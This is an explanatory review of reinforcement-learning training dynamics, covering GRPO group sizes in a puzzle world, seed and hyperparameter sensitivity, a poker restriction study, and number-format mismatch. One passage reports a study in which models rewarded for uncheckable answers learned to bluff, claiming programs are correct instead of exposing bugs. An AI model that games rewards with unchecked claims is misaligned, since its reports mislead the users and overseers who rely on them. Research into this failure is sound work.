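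Churn is more dangerous when an agent can't see how its new choices turn out. In earlier experiments that Schaul and colleagues discuss, researchers copied a strong agent and continued to train the copy on data from the original, whose policy was held fixed. The copy became unstable and sometimes collapsed. Churn may be part of the reason, since each update changes the copy's choices in many states and the original's data don't show how those choices would turn out. An agent that acts on its own policy soon experiences the results of its new mistakes and can correct them.

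## Training runs that learn a behaviour everywhere or not at all

An agent's own experience does not help it learn about a good action that it almost never takes. Ruben Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues at the University of Deusto studied this problem in a controlled experiment, reported in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (November 2026). They made a useful behaviour rare in small language models and then trained the models by reinforcement learning. In nearly every run, the model learned the behaviour in all the situations they tested or in none.

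### A puzzle world with a known prior

The models play short text puzzles. In each room, an obstacle such as a locked chest blocks the exit, and two tools, such as a key and a hammer, lie next to it. In most rooms the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a few changed rooms the key never works and the hammer does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so a player whose key fails can't tell whether it was bad luck or the room is a changed one. The tests use nine rules of this kind, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool, and the training games include 30 more.

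Suppose 5% of chests have changed. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a chest has changed after k failures of the key is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

The chance that the chest has changed is 21% after the key fails once, 57% after two failures and 87% after three. If the player has one try left, the hammer wins with that probability, and the key wins with 0.8 times the probability that the chest is normal. The hammer becomes the better bet once the chance of a changed chest passes 44%, so the best player tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

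With an ordinary language model, nobody knows how strongly its training text favours the key. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues avoided this problem by generating all the text themselves. A scripted player produced 9 million games, switching to the hammer after k failures with exactly the probability above, and they trained a model with 10.7 million parameters on those games alone. They then computed the model's switch probability, which is the probability it gives to using the hammer divided by the combined probability it gives to using the hammer or the key. The switch probability was 22% after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly the Bayesian figures.

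Reinforcement learning with GRPO made these models more decisive. The probability of switching fell from 22% to 10% after one failure, when the key is still the better choice, and rose from 56% to 77% after two failures.

For the main experiment, the researchers mixed in games by another scripted player, which keeps trying the key until it has failed four times. By then it is too late to win under the move limits used in reinforcement learning. The more games this player contributes, the less often the model sees a timely switch. The researchers used seven levels of rarity, ranging from a switch in one of every 23 decisions after two failures to one in every 23,000.

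### Nine rules or none

A run counts as having learned a rule if, for that rule, its probability of switching after two or three failures rises by more than 0.05 and by more than measurement noise could explain. A run takes off if it learns more than half of the nine rules.

Of 210 runs, 138 learned no rule, 53 learned all nine, and 19 fell in between. When switches were most frequent, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch. At the lowest frequency where any run learned, 10 of 30 did. None of the 90 runs learned when the switch appeared in at most one in 232 decisions. In those runs, training reduced the small probability that the base model gave the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

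In the successful runs, the model learned a general strategy of trying the other tool after the usual one fails. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

The number of rules learned doesn't by itself show that the runs form two separate groups. If training moves all nine switch probabilities together, a run scores zero when they rise by 0.04 and nine when they rise by 0.06. The direction of change is better evidence, because where the switch was rarest, the failed runs moved towards the key instead of falling just short of the threshold. The ten runs in each condition also started from ten different base models, each with its own corpus, so randomness in reinforcement learning was not the only difference between them.

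### Groups that produce no gradient

Because GRPO scores each attempt against its group's average, a group whose attempts all fail or all succeed has only zero advantages and produces no gradient. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the update for all the cases in between. With k successes among N attempts, the variant of GRPO in the puzzle experiments, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, moves the weights in proportion to

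k(N − k)/N² × (S − F)

Here S is the average direction that makes the successful attempts more likely, and F is the same average for the failures. The multiplier is zero when k is 0 or N and largest when half the attempts succeed.

If each of a group's N attempts succeeds with probability p, the group produces no gradient with probability p^N + (1 − p)^N. When the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight produce no gradient. Bay and Yearick estimate from the solve rates of 215,608 maths problems that 44% of groups of eight would produce no gradient. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 69% in one run of a nine-billion-parameter model with groups of four.

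In a changed room of the puzzle world, the key always fails, so a group of attempts there has no effect on training unless at least one switches to the hammer in time and wins. In normal rooms, most winning attempts use the key, so groups with mixed results reinforce its use. A model that rarely tries the hammer therefore gets plenty of training in favour of the key and almost none against it.

### Counting successful groups

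Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues turned this into a prediction. For each problem in a run, they computed from the base model the probability q that a single attempt makes a winning switch. A group of N attempts then contains at least one winner with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. Adding this up over all the groups gives D, the expected number of successful groups. They fitted a curve to 400 runs, which works out at roughly

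chance of take-off = 1 − exp(−0.0032 × D^1.5)

The chance is 10% when D is about 10, 50% when D is about 35, and 90% when D is about 80.

D depends on how a run groups its attempts. A standard run makes 102,400 attempts, which can be split into 25,600 groups of 4 or 400 groups of 256. If 5% of problems reward switching, 1,280 of the small groups could contain a winning switch, but only about 20 of the large ones. Switching after two failures takes six moves (pick up the key, use it twice, pick up the hammer, use it, leave). Move limits are spread evenly from four to seven, so only half the problems allow the switch, which halves both numbers.

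Suppose that on the remaining problems each attempt has a 4% chance of a winning switch, close to the one-in-23 rate in the corpus. The fitted curve then gives:

| Attempts per group | Groups in the run | Groups where a switch could win | Expected successful groups | Predicted chance of take-off | Runs that took off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 640 | 96 | 96% | 9 of 10 |
| 16 | 6,400 | 160 | 77 | 89% | 9 of 10 |
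| 64 | 1,600 | 40 | 37 | 52% | 3 of 10 |
| 256 | 400 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 1 of 10 |

The 4% is a round number for illustration, but the researchers measured q for each base model. Every row contains about 102 winning switches, so if only the number of winning attempts mattered, group size would make no difference. With groups of 256, nearly every group that could succeed does, but there are only ten such groups, with about ten winners each.

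The researchers say a second winner adds little because the group already points towards the hammer. But by the formula above, the raw gradient from ten winners in a group of 256 is almost ten times as large as the gradient from one. The optimiser probably accounts for part of the effect. The runs used AdamW, which scales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so ten winners in one batch move the weights less than ten winners spread over many batches. However, counting groups also gave the best predictions under plain gradient descent, which has no such scaling, so the reason is not fully clear.

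The best group size depends on the task and the compute budget. Nie and colleagues' model scored 28.4% on a maths test when trained with groups of four and 81.7% with groups of eight, averaged over seven seeds. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) fixed the number of attempts per problem and usually found the best accuracy with groups of 32 or more. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), small groups were best for 7B models on a low compute budget and large groups on a high one. Small groups work better in the puzzle world because few of its problems reward the new behaviour, and large groups use up the budget before the run has covered enough of those problems.

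### Repetition, larger budgets and restarts

If learning depends on the number of groups sampled, returning to an old problem should help, because each return gives another chance of a successful attempt. When runs with groups of 256 saw the same 400 problems eight times instead of once, the number that learned the behaviour rose from 1 of 10 to 10 of 10. Those runs also had eight times as many training steps, but extra steps alone don't seem to help. When 1,600 problems were spread over four times as many steps, without repeats, the result stayed at 6 of 10.

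Repetition helped even when the number of groups stayed the same. Of 10 runs, 6 took off when each problem was seen once or 4 times, 8 when it was seen 8 times, and all 10 when it was seen 32 or 64 times. The count predicted about 6 in every case. It uses the base model's chance of success, but that chance grows as the model practises. After 100 steps, the chance of a winning switch had grown sixfold on problems the model had seen eight times, and about 2.5-fold on problems it had never seen. In runs without repeats, the chance had fallen to 0.7 of its starting value.

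Larger budgets worked about as well as the count predicted. At a rate of one switch in 232 decisions, no run had taken off on the standard budget. With four and eight times that budget, 15 of 20 runs took off, against a prediction of 15.1. For a switch ten times rarer, the curve implies that a run would need about 40 times the standard budget for an even chance of taking off, which nobody has tested. The budget needed may be larger still, because the count doesn't include the fall in the hammer's probability before a run produces its first winners.

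Dividing a fixed budget among several fresh starts from the base model made take-off less likely. With 1, 2, 4 or 8 starts, 9, 7, 5 and 3 of 10 seeds had at least one take-off. The curve's exponent of 1.5 implies such a loss, because dividing D among m starts replaces D^1.5 with m × (D/m)^1.5, which is smaller by a factor of √m. With an exponent of 1, dividing the budget would make no difference, so the fitted value suggests that successes build on one another. Continuing a failed run worked in 21 of 30 cases, compared with 9 of 10 when starting from the base model, but this difference could be due to chance.

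Researchers can also create successful groups artificially. In *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)*, Ken Ding (2026) took maths problems on which all 16 attempts had failed and attached to the model a small set of extra weights trained on the worked solutions. The model then tried the problems again, and Ding discarded the extra weights after each step. Only 5.8% of the new attempts succeeded, but about 43% of the 10,864 failed groups gained at least one success, which is enough to produce a gradient. Average scores on maths benchmarks rose by 3.8 points. The method needs worked solutions, not just final answers.

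### Twelve changes to the recipe

A rule fitted to one recipe might describe only that recipe, so Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues repeated seven of their tests under twelve changes to the recipe. They raised and lowered the learning rate, removed the limit on gradient size, and replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent. They also divided the advantage by the group's standard deviation, added a strong penalty for drifting from the base model, and used models with 1.3 million and 85 million parameters. Including those with the original recipe, there were 910 runs.

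In every setting, the number of successful groups predicted take-off better than the number of winning attempts or distinct problems did. But runs with a lower learning rate or plain gradient descent needed two to three times as many successful groups to take off, and runs with the penalty or the divided advantage needed about one and a half times as many. Changing the model size or the limit on gradient size made no detectable difference to the number needed.

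A single curve, with its threshold shifted for each change, fitted all 910 runs. When the researchers predicted the results for a left-out setting from the rest, the prediction worked if the setting lay between others, but not for lower learning rates or new model sizes. Counting successful groups therefore seems to work across recipes, but the number a run needs has to be measured again.

### A steep probability curve

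The chance of take-off rises smoothly with D, which has to grow about eightfold, from 10 to 80, to raise that chance from 10% to 90%. The even odds at 35 successful groups therefore do not mark a critical value. Individual runs still end up far apart because each outcome is all-or-nothing.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the training data of a pretrained model. They made 80 copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter model, randomly reset the last layers of each, and continued training them on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, the copies split into a group that learned the answer format and a group that never did. Above 20%, all 80 learned it.

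In the model of GRPO that Rad and colleagues analyse, with a perfect checker, learning can begin unless an action's initial probability is exactly zero. A softmax policy gives every action a probability above zero, so in principle it can learn even a rare action with enough training budget. The limited evidence from the puzzle experiments fits this, since a larger budget made it possible to learn a switch that had looked impossible to learn.

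Chance can also blur a threshold set by the reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied rewards that give b for an answer nobody can check, such as "this program is correct", and r for a checkable one, such as an input that exposes a bug. If the model finds a valid input with probability p, the honest answer to a buggy program earns pr on average, while bluffing earns b. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in bluffing. Slightly below 1, the outcome depended on whether training raised p before bluffs replaced the honest attempts. On a logic task with the same structure, all four runs at 0.95 recovered. On a harder version, none of the three runs at 0.92 recovered, though they ended 20% to 47% honest.

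In a control experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start but no extra reward for improvement. All four control runs at 0.95 collapsed into bluffing, so two rewards that began with equal value led to opposite results.

### Why the rules are learned together

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that all the rules share one mechanism inside the network. Every rule involves an obstacle, a usual tool and an alternative, so each successful group may strengthen a general tendency to switch to the alternative after failure. Once strong enough, that tendency would affect all nine rules. The researchers have not looked inside the models to check.

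Experiments on a different failure make the idea more plausible. Some methods train a language model without correct answers, by rewarding whichever answer it gives most often. With too many problems, the model can collapse to giving the same answer to all of them. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Peize Ding (2026) explains this collapse with a model in which each of N problems has a private parameter and all N share another. Each private parameter gets only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared one gets the signal from every problem. Adding problems therefore slows the private parameters but not the shared one, which dominates beyond some number of problems.

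In one set of simulations, that number was about 536. At 584 problems, some runs still learned the behaviour everywhere and others not at all, even with identical settings, depending only on sampling noise. Peize Ding then tested the cause in a small network that compared sums of digits. Ding eliminated the collapse by changing the output so that no parameter could push all answers the same way, and the collapse returned when such a parameter was added back. Nobody has done the equivalent test on the puzzle models.

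### From puzzles to larger models

The puzzle world is synthetic, with a vocabulary of 108 tokens, and the largest models have 85 million parameters. The experiments cover one behaviour, switching after one's own failures, and one family of algorithms, GRPO. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried to use OLMo-3-7B, a public language model, but its final version won only 60% of the games in normal rooms, mostly because it replied with invalid actions. They could not run the reinforcement-learning experiment on it.

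Larger models show parts of the pattern. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters that made almost no progress on programming tasks for a long time and then improved abruptly.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained several public models to produce a film quotation, rewarding them only for the complete text. A model that initially produced the quotation 3.5% of the time reached 99.9%. Others went from 0.48% to 10% and from 0.31% to 0.71%, and one that never produced it in 10,000 samples stayed at zero. The models differ in size and family as well as in starting probability, so the comparison is rough.

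The result depended on how attempts were scored as well as on the starting probability. On a competition maths problem, a model that began at 3.9%, slightly higher than the successful film-quotation model, reached only about 10%. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for correct intermediate steps, the same model reached 92%. Partial credit lets a group of attempts produce a gradient even when none gets the final answer right.

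## Small design changes in reinforcement learning for games and simulated robots

Years before GRPO existed, researchers reported that small changes could determine whether a learner mastered a video game or learned to control a simulated robot. The best-known reports date from 2017 to 2020. They are dated, since the algorithms and code have changed, but much of reinforcement learning's reputation for fragility comes from them. Newer studies have more mixed results.

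### Changing only the seed

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained ten agents to run using HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot. The agents differed only in their random seed. All used the same training setup, based on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that limits how far each update can move the policy. When the researchers averaged the runs in two sets of five, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test comparing the two sets, averaged over the whole of training, gave p = 0.0016.

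That p-value is weaker evidence than it looks. A difference that significant should appear in about one of every 600 random splits of ten runs of one recipe, but Henderson and colleagues don't explain how they chose their split. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two fives, and the most lopsided sets the five best runs against the five worst. For ten numbers from a single bell curve, that split typically gives a p-value of around 0.003. The experiment shows that averages of five runs can mislead, but not how often.

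The confidence intervals in the same study show that run-to-run variation depended heavily on both the algorithm and the robot. With TRPO on Hopper, a one-legged robot, the 95% interval for the average return over five runs was 2,854 to 3,076, within 4% of the mean. On HalfCheetah it was 999 to 1,464, within 20% of the mean. DDPG, an algorithm that trains the policy to maximise a learned value estimate, had an interval of 607 to 2,370 on Hopper.

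A trained agent's score also varies each time it plays the same game, and this can be mistaken for variation between seeds. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then had each trained agent play its game 100 times. In some cases, all ten agents had much the same wide spread of scores, so testing each agent only a few times would have shown differences between seeds that weren't real. In others, the scores formed two clusters. One algorithm's agents averaged 2,425 on Q*bert, a score they hardly ever got. Individual agents had scores in both clusters, so the clusters did not come from training succeeding with some seeds and failing with others. On Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only when Clary and colleagues pooled the agents' scores, which does point to differences between training runs.

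### Details that only the code contains

A paper may describe an algorithm in a page of equations, but writing a program to run it requires many further decisions. Henderson and colleagues tested three public implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah, running each five times with the same network size. The average returns were 1,939, 834 and 205, although the three implementations would look the same to someone who read only the equations.

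PPO began as a simpler alternative to TRPO and often scored higher. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, traced most of that gain to "code-level optimizations", which appear only in the code or as side remarks in a paper. These details also changed how the algorithms behaved during training. Implementation details, rather than the algorithm itself, may therefore explain a higher score. Parr (2024), in *Reproducibility*, a set of university lecture slides, counts nine poorly documented optimisations in PPO.

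Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, built more than 50 design choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated control tasks. Some low-level details mattered as much as the choice of algorithm, according to a summary by Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. Its examples are the policy's initial weights, the rescaling of observations, and how the network's output becomes a probability distribution over actions.

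Developers do get details like these wrong. In *µPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) analysed 2,787 posts from programming forums and code repositories to find real faults in reinforcement-learning projects. They found seven cases of missing reward scaling, seven of missing or poor rescaling of observations, and five in which the program mishandled the signal for whether an episode had ended or merely run out of time. The counts include only mistakes that people noticed and discussed, so they may miss those that just lower the final score.

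### Hyperparameters and the tuning budget

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, so it should not affect an ideal learner. When Henderson and colleagues did this with DDPG on HalfCheetah, the agent failed to learn at multipliers below 0.01. Adding a normalisation layer to the network altered the effect. Unlike a new reward in Jueng's grid world, which could change which behaviour was best, this rescaling left the task the same. A hundredfold change is large, but rewards in different environments can easily differ by that much.

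Omi and colleagues ran the largest recent study of such settings, training 162,864 policies using ten algorithms and 114 datasets. The tasks included simulated robots, mazes and Atari games. All the training was offline, meaning the learners learned from fixed recordings of behaviour and never acted in the environment until the final test. For most combinations of algorithm and dataset, the researchers tried 200 different hyperparameter configurations.

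The number of configurations tried affected which algorithm looked best. On the robot and maze tasks, most of the improvement in scores came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. On Atari, the ranking was fairly stable after 10 to 25 trials, while scores kept rising. In a comparison on 49 datasets, implicit Q-learning ranked below batch-constrained Q-learning when both used settings based on their inventors' recommendations, but above it after Omi and colleagues tuned both.

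Changing the hyperparameters produced more variation in scores than changing the seed in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, or in 83% after the researchers removed outlying configurations. This is partly because they searched a wide range of hyperparameters. Among the best quarter of configurations, scores varied about as much as they did between seeds, so a well-tuned learner may tolerate further small adjustments.

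To find out which settings mattered, Omi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each setting and the score, separately for each task, and then calculated each setting's share of the total. One to three settings usually dominated, but which ones often varied by task. For ACT, an imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions, the learning rate mattered most overall, but the length of the action sequence mattered more on five of the robot and maze datasets, including one kitchen task and two with a humanoid robot. On Atari, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm.

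The method exaggerates this concentration somewhat. VQ-BeT, another imitation method, has 12 tuned settings, and the top three had a median share of 74.5%. Omi and colleagues compare this with the 25% expected if all 12 mattered equally. But picking the top three after seeing the results favours settings whose correlations are large by chance. If none of the 12 had an effect, the top three would still get about half of the total. The measured share is well above that, but chance may explain some of the cases where the top setting changes between tasks. A rank correlation can also miss a setting that works best in the middle of its range.

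The same data contain evidence against extreme fragility. Omi and colleagues built new defaults from the median of each setting among the best 10% of trials on other tasks, then tested six algorithms with them on 25 environments they had left out. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 matches the policy that generated the data, the middle half of the scores averaged 0.47 with a software library's defaults, 0.70 with the new ones and 0.93 with full tuning. The new defaults therefore closed half the gap between the library's defaults and full tuning, which would be unlikely if good settings were isolated points that moved with every task.

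### Network size

In the 2017 experiments, PPO scored 2,790 on Hopper when its policy network had two hidden layers of 64 units each, and 61 when the layers had 400 and 300 units. Each score is an average of five runs, and both network sizes were common at the time. The change requires editing two numbers in the code, but it raises the number of connections between the hidden layers from 4,096 to 120,000.

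TRPO scored slightly better with the larger network, and PPO still scored 2,704 when Henderson and colleagues enlarged only the network that estimates values, so the larger network did not make the task harder in general. PPO probably did worse with it because each update changed the policy too much. The KL divergence between the policies before and after an update, which measures how much their action probabilities differ, was on average 33.5 times as large with the larger network. In effect, the larger network also raised the step size, and the researchers suggest that adjusting the learning rate or PPO's limit on policy changes might compensate.

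A newer set of tests found mostly gradual effects. Eshwar, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Policy Iteration*, tested a method they had invented, which changes how a Q-learning agent estimates values. It pushes each estimate upwards but penalises it for exceeding its target, so that the estimates should stay below the true returns. They compared it with PPO, a deep Q-network (DQN) and a variant called Double DQN on CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The highest possible return is 99.3, and the averages over ten runs were:

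| Units in each hidden layer | Double DQN | DQN | PPO | Reliable Policy Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21.6 | 42.4 | 89.8 | 85.4 |
| 16 | 38.1 | 39.2 | 97.5 | 94.6 |
| 32 | 57.7 | 52.3 | 96.4 | 99.0 |
| 64 | 68.2 | 61.3 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| 128 | 69.3 | 69.6 | 99.3 | 98.7 |
| 256 | 70.8 | 75.0 | 99.3 | 98.9 |

No algorithm suddenly starts or stops working at a particular width, but an average over ten runs could hide a split between successful and failed runs. DQN's scores at eight units had a standard deviation of 27, which is consistent with such a split.

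PPO tolerated different network widths on CartPole but not on Inverted Pendulum, a second balancing task in which the agent chooses from a continuous range of forces. Its score there fell from 85.5 with 32 units per layer to 59.0 with 512, while Reliable Policy Iteration and two other algorithms stayed above 94 at every size. Sensitivity to network size therefore seems to depend on both the algorithm and the task.

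### Removing a poker player's choices

In *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Kujur (2026) changed which actions an agent could take. The main experiments use Kuhn poker, a tiny game with three cards. Each player puts in one chip and receives a card. The first player either bets another chip or checks (passes without betting), and a player who faces a bet must call (match it) or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. With perfect play on both sides, the first player loses an average of 1/18 (about 0.056) of a chip per hand.

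Kujur had a Q-learning program play both sides for 20,000 hands and, in some runs, restricted the first player's choices halfway through. With no restriction, the first player's result averaged −0.034 over 20 seeds. The average was −0.065 when the player could not make the opening bet but could still call or fold later, and −0.926 when it had no betting decisions at all, including calls. *A Minimal Decision Capacity Threshold Prevents Catastrophic Exploitation in Self-Play RL*, a conference abstract on the same work, reports −0.07 and −0.93 for the two restrictions over five seeds and describes a sharp threshold between having no decisions and having one.

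The two restrictions differ in code by little more than one entry in a list of legal moves, but they have very different effects on the game. A player who must check, and then fold to any bet, has no choices to learn and no influence on the result, so the opponent can win a chip per hand by always betting. Because this opponent acted at random 15% of the time to explore, it still checked in 7.5% of hands, which are worth nothing on average. The first player's expected result is therefore −0.925 chips per hand, almost exactly what was measured. The learning worked well, and the first player's losses came from the rules.

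By contrast, a perfect player who loses only the option to open with a bet does no worse on average, because one of the first player's many optimal strategies in Kuhn poker is to always check first. The experiment therefore compares a restriction that doesn't change a perfect player's average result with one that lowers it by nearly a whole chip per hand.

The threshold also disappears if the restriction varies continuously. Suppose the first player can never open with a bet but may call in a random fraction q of hands, and the opponent can't tell which. For q up to two thirds, the opponent's best strategy is still to bet every time, and the first player's average result is

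−1 + 4q/3

The result is −0.99 when calling is possible in 1% of hands, −0.87 at 10% and −0.33 at 50%, with no sudden jump as the percentage reaches zero. Keeping one decision point made such a difference in the experiment because that decision comes up in about 47% of hands. Kujur proves that the benefit of keeping a decision is proportional to how often it arises. In Leduc poker, a larger game, removing every bet and raise still leaves a choice between calling and folding. The average result was −0.31 with that restriction, compared with −0.10 when only the opening move was restricted.

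Against an opponent that kept playing its equilibrium strategy, the player without any choices lost only 0.228 per hand. Most of the loss in self-play therefore came from the opponent learning to exploit the restriction. When Kujur restored the missing actions, the result recovered to −0.025 within a few hands, so the restriction did no lasting damage to the learner.

### Cases with little variation between seeds

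Some training setups produce agents with similar success rates across random seeds. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) studied offline learners that must reach a given goal, such as steering a four-legged robot through a maze or moving a cube with a robot arm. They tested four algorithms on four tasks, with 64 combinations of two settings and five seeds for each. The average variance in success rate between seeds ranged from 0.001 to 0.006, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 3 to 8 percentage points. This variation is noticeable but far smaller than it would be if some seeds succeeded and others failed.

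The training procedure helped keep that figure low. Töpperwien and colleagues divided training into four phases and started all runs in each later phase from one shared checkpoint, a saved copy of a successful agent. After the first phase, the seeds affected only the order of the data and the choice of training goals. Kwok and colleagues found that small changes have their largest effects at the very start of training, and the shared checkpoints remove most of that period from the comparison. The average also includes configurations that fail with every seed, which have almost no variance because all their runs score near zero.

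The algorithms were sensitive to their settings even though their results varied little between seeds. On the medium-sized maze, 66% and 59% of configurations for two of the algorithms came within 10% of that algorithm's best success rate, but only 3%, or two configurations out of 64, did so for each of the other two. The pattern reversed on the cube task, where the share fell from 59% to 2% for an algorithm based on learned distances between states and rose from 3% to 56% for one based on the values of states. The distance-based algorithm never succeeded more than 18% of the time on the cube.

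One of the sensitive algorithms became more tolerant of different configurations when Töpperwien and colleagues used three recorded rewards in each learning target instead of one. The share of near-best configurations on the maze rose from 3% to 20%, and the best success rate rose from 70% to 79%.

### What may separate stable from unstable learners

Offline training could explain the small differences between seeds in the goal-reaching study, because the policy's actions do not determine its next training data. Patterson and colleagues named the stream of experience as one of two main sources of variation between runs, and a fixed dataset removes most of the variation from that source. However, the goal-reaching study included no online runs of the same algorithms for comparison, and its hyperparameter results show that a learner can be very sensitive to its settings even when the data never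 change.

There is more direct evidence for the effect of the starting point. Töpperwien and colleagues retrained two of their algorithms on the maze from random weights instead of the shared checkpoints, using three seeds per configuration. The share of near-best configurations fell from 36% to 14% for the distance-based algorithm and from 5% to 2% for a value-based one. A learner works well with a wider range of settings when it starts from a good policy than when it starts from random weights. Fine-tuning an existing agent may therefore be safer than training a new one with the same settings, at least on a task the agent already handles.

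The way a learner estimates values can also affect its performance. On CartPole, DQN and Double DQN often predicted returns above the maximum possible, and with small networks they learned to balance the pole and then lost more than half of their best performance. Eshwar and colleagues changed the rule for fitting the estimates but still had the learner choose the action with the highest estimate. With eight units per layer, this change doubled DQN's final score and prevented the collapse. This suggests that errors in the estimates caused much of the instability, though the tasks were simple and the method's inventors ran the test.

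Easy tasks can also make learners look more stable than they are. With the three largest networks, PPO reached the maximum score on CartPole, with a standard deviation of 0.0. Differences between agents don't show up when they all get the maximum score, and the same ten agents might vary on a harder task.

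## Small design changes in training language-model agents

A language-model agent starts reinforcement learning with a network that can already follow instructions and often solve part of the task, but many training runs still collapse. The score climbs for a few hundred steps and then falls, sometimes to zero. Whether a run collapses can depend on something as minor as the format in which the computer stores its numbers, even though a good starting policy made learners less sensitive to their settings in the maze experiments.

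### Two programs, one model

During training, the model writes a batch of attempts and then learns from them. Separate programs usually handle these two steps. An inference engine generates the text quickly, one token at a time. A training engine then processes the finished text in parallel, computes the probability of every token, and calculates how to change the weights. Both programs use the same weights and, in theory, compute the same function.

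The two engines' results differ slightly because computers round numbers and the engines add them in different orders. BF16, the usual format for training large models, stores 7 bits of a number's fraction, so the next number it can represent above 1 is 1.0078. Suppose a program adds 1, 0.003 and 0.003, rounding after each step. If it starts with the 1, each 0.003 is rounded away and the total stays at 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total rounds to 1.0078. A language model does a huge number of additions for every token, so these differences can arise at many points.

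The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so errors in those probabilities multiply. If the training engine gives every token a probability 0.1% higher than the inference engine does, their probabilities for the whole response differ by a factor of 1.001^1000, or about 2.7, after 1,000 tokens, and by a factor of about 3,000 after 8,000 tokens. Random errors of the same size would do much less harm because they would mostly cancel. The typical difference would then be about 3% after 1,000 tokens and 9% after 8,000.

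The disagreement matters because policy-gradient methods assume that the policy being updated also produced the attempts. Here a slightly different policy produced them, so training is mildly off-policy, as in the two-state problem where the estimate grew without limit. The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each attempt's effect by the ratio of its probability in the training engine to its probability in the inference engine, so an attempt with a ratio of 2.7 counts 2.7 times. Because a few attempts with very large ratios could dominate a batch, engineers cap the ratio or discard attempts above a limit. Discarding attempts with ratios above 3 would exclude every response longer than about 1,100 tokens if a steady error raised the ratio by 0.1% per token.

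### Switching from BF16 to FP16

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, argue that BF16 is the root cause of these collapses. They propose returning to FP16, an older 16-bit format that stores 10 bits of the fraction. Its numbers near 1 are eight times closer together than BF16's, and in the example above both orders of addition give 1.0059. However, FP16 has a much smaller range, with a largest number of about 65,500, and very small gradients can round to zero. Training programs avoid this rounding by multiplying the loss by a large factor before they compute the gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same factor. Common software already includes this step, so the switch takes only a few lines of code.

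For their main test, Qi and colleagues chose 1,460 maths problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved in between 20% and 80% of its attempts. The model could already solve each problem some of the time, so a sound training method should bring it close to 100%. They ran several of the methods in two software frameworks, which explains the pairs of scores below:

| Format and method | Best training accuracy | Result |
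|---|---|---|
| BF16, GRPO without correction | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| BF16, GRPO with a capped ratio for each token | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| BF16, GRPO discarding responses with high ratios | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16, simple policy gradient with importance sampling | 99% | Stable |

On a separate maths competition test, the stable BF16 method scored 34% and the FP16 method 39%. Other models showed the same pattern. A model with 3 billion parameters became unstable in BF16 after about 150 steps, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained through a small set of added weights collapsed after about 600 steps. Both kept training steadily in FP16. The algorithms that had behaved differently in BF16 all reached about the same score in FP16.

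Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about the same in FP16 and BF16, so FP16 does not simply make the model better at maths. A further experiment points more directly to the disagreement between the engines. Qi and colleagues kept the training engine in BF16 and raised only the inference engine to FP32, a 32-bit format. That run stayed stable, even though the training engine's rounding had not changed. Generating text in FP32 took nearly three times as long, so the change is useful for testing the cause but slow as a remedy.

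Qi and colleagues do not report repeated seeds for these comparisons. However, they compared the two formats about a dozen times, across several algorithms and model families, and FP16 performed better every time. Chance variation between seeds is therefore unlikely to explain the overall advantage, though it could have affected the size of any one difference.

### Collapses in FP16

Training can still collapse at higher precision. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 13,000 maths problems. In BF16, the smaller model collapsed at around step 300, just as the disagreement between the two engines grew sharply. When they switched to FP16, which is more precise, training collapsed in a similar way.

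Zhang and colleagues then cut the learning rate to a tenth. The disagreement stayed small, even though the number format was unchanged. If rounding noise depended only on the format, changing the learning rate would not affect it, so the disagreement must also depend on the weights that training produces. The researchers suspect that large updates move the weights to values that make the model's output unusually sensitive to small errors, but they have not shown this directly.

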